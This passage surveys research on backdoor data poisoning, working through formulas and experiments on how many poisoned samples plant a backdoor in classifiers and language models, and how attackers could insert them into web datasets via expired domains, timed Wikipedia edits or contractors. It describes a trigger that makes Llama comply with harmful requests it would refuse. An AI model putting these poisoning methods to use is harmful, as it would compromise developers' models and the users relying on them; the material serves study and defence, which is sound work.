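By 2023, many developers had replaced separate classifiers with a single language model trained on examples of many tasks, each with a written instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?" This method is called instruction tuning. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), by Wan and colleagues, found that about a hundred poisoned examples could affect such a model. Dai and Chen had needed about as many for an LSTM that could only judge film reviews. A later experiment planted a backdoor in much larger language models with 250 documents.

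A backdoor in an instruction-tuned model can do more damage than one in a single-task classifier, because the model uses the same parameters to classify, summarise and translate. It is also harder to measure. The attack success rate requires a target label, but a model that writes its own answers has no fixed list of labels. When Wallace and colleagues tested the "Apple iPhone" trigger, people had to read 100 generated passages and decide which were negative.

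## 2021 to 2026: how many poisoned samples a backdoor needs

Take a linear model with one input that is always zero in clean data, like the dark corner pixel in the handwritten digits. An attacker adds m poisoned samples in which this input has the value h. With the weights it learned from clean data, the model's score on these samples falls short of the attacker's target by r. Training can close the gap by giving the unused input a weight w, which adds wh to the score. If the other weights stay fixed, training looks for the w that minimises

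w²/2 + (C/2) × m × (r − wh)²

The first term penalises large weights, and C controls how hard the model tries to fit the samples, as in the SVM. Clean samples don't appear in the formula because w can't change their scores. Setting the derivative to zero gives the share of the gap that the trigger closes:

wh / r = k / (1 + k), where k = C × m × h²

If C × h² is 0.1, then 10 poisoned samples close 50% of the gap and 50 close 83%. These figures are the same whether there are a thousand clean samples or a billion.

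The answer changes if the developer minimises the average loss instead of the sum and keeps the penalty on large weights fixed. With n samples in the whole training set and a penalty of λ, the formula becomes

λw²/2 + (1/2n) × m × (r − wh)²

and k is now m × h² / (n × λ). Since m/n is the poisoning rate, the attacker now needs a fixed share of the data. The table shows how much of the gap the trigger closes when h is 1, C is 0.1 and λ is 0.01.

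| Size of training set | Sum of losses, 10 poisoned samples | Average loss, 10 poisoned samples | Average loss, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 1% | 50% |

Both versions assume that training reaches the exact minimum, which rarely happens with deep networks. Developers usually train those in small steps, each on a batch of b samples. Suppose there is no penalty on large weights. A step on a batch with one poisoned sample then moves w by (η/b) × h × (r − wh), where η is the learning rate, and a step on a clean batch doesn't move it at all. Each poisoned sample removes the same fraction q = ηh²/b of whatever gap remains, so one pass through the data closes

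1 − (1 − q)^m

of it. If q is 0.05, 14 poisoned samples close about half of the gap and 50 close 92%. Extra clean data only add steps that leave w alone, so the count matters here even though each step averages over a batch. With a penalty on large weights, every clean step would shrink w a little, and the size of the clean set would matter again.

### Spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) extended the idea of an unused input feature to any model that sorts inputs into two classes. They defined the memorisation capacity of a family of models as the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the models can label in any way while classifying clean data correctly. For linear classifiers, this capacity is at least the number of input features minus the number of independent directions in which clean data vary. If images have 784 pixels but clean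 images vary in only 600 directions, the capacity is at least 184. An attacker could then plant many backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

Manoj and Blum proved that a capacity of one is enough for a backdoor, provided that a permitted trigger moves inputs into a set the model can label freely. The number of poisoned samples that guarantees success is of the order of

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

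Here V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of models is, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The formula does not include the size of the clean training set.

The proof assumes that training finds a model with the lowest possible training error. With spare capacity, some model fits every clean and poisoned sample, so training finds one that does. A model that fits enough randomly chosen triggered samples will also give the target label to most new ones, just as a model that fits enough clean samples usually classifies new clean inputs correctly. This last step doesn't involve the clean samples, so the number of poisoned samples needed doesn't depend on how many clean ones there are.

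The theorem's formula gives a number of poisoned samples that is always enough, but it is a poor guide to the minimum because a well-chosen trigger can need far fewer. A linear classifier with 784 inputs has a VC dimension of 785, so for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 7,900, multiplied by an unspecified constant. Narcissus needed only 25 images against a far more flexible network.

A capacity of zero rules out an attack. Some linear classifiers have zero capacity when clean data fill the whole input space, because any change to the boundary then changes the output on some clean inputs. But filling the space doesn't always protect a more flexible model. Manoj and Blum describe models that take a single number between 0 and 1 as input and can switch their output a limited number of times over that range. If such a model has two switches left over after fitting the clean data,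 it can use them to change its output at one exact point, where clean data almost never fall.

The impossibility result depends on a strict definition of success, in which some model must fit all the clean and poisoned samples without error. An attacker who can tolerate a few errors on clean data might still succeed.

Manoj and Blum also examined how strong the trigger has to be. The linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the clean classes has a boundary at some distance γ from the nearest clean input. If its scores are scaled so that every clean input scores at least 1 or at most −1, its weights have length 1/γ, and a trigger of length γ or less can change a score by at most 1. Moving an input from −1 to 1 takes a change of 2, so no classifier with the original gap can fit both the clean samples and a sufficiently large set of poisoned ones. A developer who knew how wide a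 gap to expect would notice the training errors, but one who accepted a narrower gap might still train the backdoor into the model.

They also proved two results about defence, both under additional assumptions. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains on the most harmful permitted alteration of each sample, can detect poison in a training set if there is enough of it. Learning a model that resists backdoors is nearly equivalent to finding and deleting the poisoned samples, which supports the many defences that try to filter the training set.

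### Directions that clean data rarely use

Real data seldom leave an input completely unused. Suppose that in clean samples the trigger's input has an average of zero and a variance of v, and is unrelated to the model's existing errors. Any weight on it now adds noise to the clean scores. With n clean samples, this adds (C/2) × n × v × w² to the sum that training minimises, and the share of the gap closed becomes

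k / (1 + k + C × n × v)

With C = 0.1, h = 1 and v = 0.01, 10 poisoned samples close 33% of the gap when there are 1,000 clean samples but only 1% when there are 100,000. The share of poisoned samples therefore matters again, even though this version sums the losses. Making the trigger ten times as strong (h = 10) raises the figure for 100,000 clean samples to 50%. A strong trigger can thus compensate for a low poisoning rate, and the attacker does best with a trigger in a direction in which clean data hardly vary.

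In 2023, Xian, Wang and colleagues proved more general versions of both points. According to *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), Xian and Wang's team argued that a good backdoor should barely change the model's existing predictions, which favours directions of low variance. They proved this for a method that predicts by averaging the labels of nearby training points, on clean data that follow a normal distribution. As the training set grows without limit, a strong enough trigger can offset a small poisoning rate without harming clean predictions.

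A 2024 paper by several of the same researchers found that backdoor attacks on normally distributed data are most successful when they use the direction in which the data vary least. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, any backdoor that uses that direction eventually succeeds as the training set grows.

Peinemann and colleagues point out that "succeeds" has a weak meaning here. The error on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's label, only has to stay within a constant multiple of a clean model's ordinary error. If the clean error is 2% and the constant is 30, a backdoor that fails 60% of the time still counts as a success.

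The low-variance trigger that Truong and colleagues tested on photographs generally worked less well when it was fainter, which agrees with the theory in one respect. But the theory covers simple models and idealised data, and doesn't predict how many poisoned photographs a backdoor in a deep network would need.

### One very strong sample

Peinemann and colleagues proved in 2025 that a single poisoned sample can be enough to plant a backdoor, and extended the proof in a 2026 revision. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed an attacker who knew all of the training data or its exact distribution. The attacker in their proof knows the model's architecture, the training method, the number of training samples and the greatest length of any clean input, but none of the samples. An input's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

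The attacker picks a direction and adds one sample pointing that way to the training set, with length s and the target label. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of that sample to any input.

The proof is simplest for an SVM and a direction that clean data never use. The weight w in that direction affects only the poisoned sample, so training minimises

w²/2 + C × max(0, 1 − w × s)

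If the poisoned sample's length s is larger than 1/√C, the best weight is exactly 1/s and the poisoned sample scores 1. With C = 1, a length just over 1 is enough. If clean scores never go below −B, adding B times the poisoned sample to a clean input raises its score by B, to at least zero, so the model gives the target label. The poisoned and clean models give identical answers on every clean input, because those inputs have no component in the attacker's direction.

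To use such a direction, the attacker has to know one. Manoj and Blum had already shown that a random direction also works when the model has many more inputs than clean data use, because such a direction is almost at right angles to the data. Peinemann and colleagues give the length that a single sample needs in a random direction:

s > ½ × (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

R is the maximum length of a clean input, and τ is an upper bound on how closely any clean input aligns with the poisoned sample. This bound is 0 when the clean inputs are at right angles to the poisoned sample, which reduces the formula to 1/√C, and 1 when a clean input points in the same direction as the poisoned sample.

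The number of poisoned samples stays at one, but the length that sample needs grows almost in proportion to n. With 1,000 clean samples, τ = 0.1, R = 1 and C = 1, the poisoned sample must be about 100 times as long as the longest clean input. With 50,000 clean samples and the same τ, the factor is about 5,000. The proof allows for the worst case, in which every clean sample counteracts the backdoor as strongly as possible.

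In experiments, much weaker samples worked. Peinemann and colleagues tested linear models and neural networks on seven datasets, including spam, phishing websites, odd and even digits, and CIFAR-10 images sorted into vehicles and animals. One poisoned sample made the classifiers give the target label to every triggered test input. Performance on clean inputs usually stayed about the same and sometimes fell modestly. For spam and CIFAR-10, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean one. But the CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image, so it would probably push many pixels outside the range an ordinary image file can store.

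The result for neural networks holds for any number of layers, but the layers must be very wide and start from random weights, and training must not move those weights too far. The network must also use the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, and have no bias terms, the constants usually added in each layer. Without bias terms, doubling an input doubles the output, so an attacker can make the trigger so strong that the rest of the image hardly matters, as long as the network's output changes smoothly around the poisoned sample. This argument doesn't apply directly to ordinary image classifiers, which have bias terms and a limited range of pixel values.

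Peinemann and colleagues deliberately did not address detection. A sample many times longer than any other would be an obvious outlier, and a developer who limited the length of training inputs would block the attack in its guaranteed form. The theorem therefore shows that the number of poisoned samples is a poor guide to the risk when their length is unlimited, but it doesn't show that one inconspicuous photograph can plant a backdoor.

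### A guarantee that weakens with the share

For poison with correct labels, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, proved an upper limit on how often the attack fails on new inputs. Leaving out smaller terms, the limit is proportional to

(average training loss) / α

where α is the poisoned share of the target class. If that share falls to a tenth, the network has to fit the training data ten times as well for the attacker to keep the same guarantee.

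The trigger must mislead a network trained on clean data, look similar on images of every class, and produce much the same response from the network whether it appears alone or on top of an image. Narcissus roughly meets these conditions, using one pattern for all images that the attacker computes on a surrogate. However, its pattern strengthens the target class, while the first condition requires one that weakens it.

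The formula can still be consistent with the idea that the count is what matters, because the average training loss is the total loss divided by the number of samples. If the total loss and the target class's proportion of the data stay the same as the dataset grows, the average loss and α shrink at the same rate, and their ratio depends only on the number of poisoned samples. If the average loss stays the same instead, the poisoned share matters. The linear model behaved in the same two ways. Another term in the limit, which measures the network's flexibility, typically shrinks more slowly than α, so the guarantee still gets weaker as the dataset grows with a fixed number of poisoned samples.

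The limit is the highest failure rate that the proof allows. The real rate may be far lower, so a weaker guarantee doesn't mean a weaker attack.

Yu and colleagues also showed that the error on clean inputs is at most (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) times the error on the poisoned training set, plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. The factor is 4 without poison and about 4.2 when a tenth of the target class is poisoned (α = 0.1), so a network that fits its training data well should still classify clean inputs well.

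### How much poison can the best learner tolerate?

The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2022, seems to imply the opposite. It holds that if a learner needs n clean samples to predict accurately, a training set of N samples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If 1,000 images are enough to learn a task, a set of 50,000 can tolerate around 50 poisoned images and a set of 500,000 around 500, up to a constant factor, so the tolerable number grows with the dataset. They proved the conjecture in several special cases but not in general.

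To see where the ratio comes from, suppose the right answer for some input depends on evidence that appears in only one in 1,000 samples. A learner needs roughly 1,000 samples to see this evidence, and a set of 50,000 contains it about 50 times. An attacker who adds 50 samples with the opposite evidence forces even a perfect learner to guess, much as the adversary does in Kearns and Li's proof.

The defender's side of the conjecture comes from voting schemes, such as Levine and Feizi's, that train one network on each part of the data. If 1,000 samples are enough to train a good network, a set of a million can train 1,000 networks, and 250 added samples can change at most 250 votes. A vote of 800 to 200 for "stop" would still be at least 550 to 450. A set of 50,000 samples would train only 50 networks, and 250 well-placed samples could corrupt all of them.

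An ordinary developer trains one network on all the data, including all 250 poisoned samples, however much of the data is clean. The conjecture is still compatible with backdoors that need a fixed number of samples, because it describes what the best possible learner could withstand, while backdoor experiments mostly measure undefended learners. More data can strengthen a defense based on voting, but only if the defender trains hundreds of networks and has them vote.

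### From 300 images to 250 documents

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2022), Carlini and Terzis measured how much poisoned data it takes to attack image-text models. These models train on pictures and captions from the web, learning to match each picture with its own caption. They can then classify an image by choosing which of several captions, such as "a photo of a dog", fits it best. Poisoning 300 images in a dataset of three million, or 0.01%, made the model misclassify test images that had a small patch added. Making the model misclassify one particular test image took only three poisoned images.

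The 300 images are a tiny share of the dataset, but Chen and colleagues had used fewer, only 57, for their sunglasses trigger. The figure alone also does not show whether 300 would still be enough in a dataset a hundred times larger.

To tell whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training data, an experimenter has to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the poison fixed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, training language models of four sizes from scratch. The trigger was a short string, and the backdoor made the model write gibberish after it. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

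Larger models usually train on more text, and Souly and colleagues gave each about 20 tokens per parameter. The 250 poisoned documents therefore made up a smaller share of the data for each larger model:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
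| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Models of different sizes also developed the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

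Model size and data size grew together in this test, so the larger models might have needed less poison, offsetting the effect of the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues partly checked this by training the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, which again made little difference. The amount of text varied only fourfold for each model in this check, but more than twentyfold across the four model sizes in the main test.

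A second set of experiments continued the training of Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from saved checkpoints. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. A further test started from three points in training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. Each time, four batches made up entirely of poisoned samples were enough to install the backdoor. On eight standard tests of ability, one of the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the original.

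The attacker needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data, and that putting the samples in fewer batches reduces the number of those steps. The linear calculation doesn't predict this effect, because in it several poisoned samples in one batch only make a larger step. An attacker who scatters documents over the web would rarely have this problem.

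### Fine-tuning on a fixed number of samples

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data used to fine-tune existing models. In one test, the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the number of poisoned samples required. The model still refused almost all harmful requests without the trigger, including those that contained a phrase similar to the trigger.

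Another test used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. The attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total.

The dependence on dataset size was not exactly zero. Using a program that searches for simple formulas, Souly and colleagues fitted this one to the Llama results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

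where β is the number of poisoned samples and n the size of the dataset. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. In general, the number required grows in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is extremely slow. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit nearly as well within the range they tested, so this one shouldn't be stretched to datasets of a billion samples. They found no dependence on dataset size at all in the Pythia experiments.

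The training settings had a larger effect than the clean data. On a set of 1,000 samples, lowering the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned samples needed for an 80% success rate from 20 to 90. The linear calculation correctly predicts an increase, because each sample closes less of the gap at a lower learning rate. But it predicts a roughly sixteenfold increase, and the actual increase was less than fivefold.

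The order of the samples mattered too. When all of the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, later training on clean data eventually reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. Clean samples can't affect the trigger's weight in the linear model, but a language model has no weight reserved for the trigger, so training on other text gradually changes the parameters that store the backdoor. Poison at the end worked well with 100 or more samples at a constant learning rate, but not when the rate fell towards zero, as in many training schedules. Poison scattered throughout, which is what an attacker would most likely achieve, was the most reliable.

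Enough poisoned samples to plant a backdoor may be too few to keep it there through later training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia and GPT-3.5 models on examples of the correct behaviour, with German questions answered in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. These examples were well matched to the backdoor, and a developer who didn't know about it could only choose such examples by luck. Still, 250 documents is the number needed to plant a backdoor during the first stage of training, and Souly and colleagues don't claim that the backdoor would survive until the model reached its users.

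### What carries over to classifiers

The language-model results are more direct evidence than any image or sentiment experiment described so far on whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned samples or their share of the training data. But the figure of 250 documents does not transfer to classifiers. A language model learns to predict every token, so 250 documents with at least 400 random tokens each give it at least 100,000 random tokens to learn from, while a poisoned photograph gives a classifier one label.

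On the other hand, the language models were trained on their text essentially once, while developers of classifiers usually go through the training set many times. Chen and colleagues' face recognition network probably trained on its 57 poisoned faces thousands of times in total. This repetition is one reason small counts can be enough in a classifier, so any poison count should be reported with the number of passes.

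The fine-tuning tests are closer to classification. Answering in English or German is nearly a two-way choice, and the success rate measures the same kind of outcome as it does for a sentiment classifier. The 50 to 90 samples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo are similar to the number Dai and Chen used, whose trigger sentences succeeded more than 80% of the time with about 100 poisoned film reviews. However, Dai and Chen tested only one size of training set, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

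Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the closest test on image classifiers, keeping the poisoning rate at 1% across datasets of different sizes. If only the number of poisoned samples mattered, their attacks should have worked better on larger datasets, which contained more of them. If only the percentage mattered, the success rate should have stayed the same. Neither pattern appeared consistently. Their attacks used correct labels, and some targeted a single photograph, so the results are weak evidence about simple dirty-label attacks, which pair a trigger with a wrong label.

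The theory gives a reason to expect a fixed count for some triggers but not others. A yellow square on a stop sign almost never occurs in clean data, so training on clean images has little effect on the weights that detect it. The triggers that Souly and colleagues chose, a fixed short string in the gibberish tests and three fixed Latin words in the others, are probably just as rare in ordinary text. A reflection in a window or a common sentence structure does occur in clean data, usually with labels other than the attacker's target. Training on those samples weakens the backdoor, so a larger clean set should require more poisoned samples. When the poisoned images are correctly labeled, a larger clean set may also help the network classify them without relying on the trigger.

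### Getting samples into a web dataset

If an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples regardless of dataset size, larger datasets are easier to poison. They include data from more websites, which gives the attacker more places to put the samples.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could get poisoned samples into a training set in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains have since expired, so anyone can buy them and put up different pictures. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, for $60. That is about 40,000 images, more than a hundred times the 300 that Carlini and Terzis needed.

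A second method targets collections that copy a site at predictable times, such as Wikipedia's regular snapshots. An attacker can edit articles just before the copy, and the snapshot preserves the edits even if a volunteer soon reverses them. According to Souly and colleagues, the 2023 paper estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used collection of text for training language models. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, a share about 1,700 times smaller.

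These methods suit some classifiers better than others. An attacker who controls a web page usually controls its captions too, and so can use wrong labels against an image-text model. If a company pays people to label the pictures it downloads, they would probably label a stop sign correctly even if its caption said "speed limit", so the attacker would need clean-label poison. Developers also often discard duplicates, broken text and pictures that don't match their captions, so an attacker would have to publish more poisoned samples than the backdoor requires.

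An attacker would more likely poison fine-tuning data through an insider. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied how feasible this is much less.

These are all estimates of what an attacker could do. Souly and colleagues cite no case of someone outside research backdooring a deployed model by poisoning its training data, and they describe their own attacks as incomplete because they did not carry one through realistic later training. The absence of known cases is limited reassurance, because the owner of a backdoored model would see normal accuracy until someone used the trigger, and might then mistake the wrong answer for an ordinary error.
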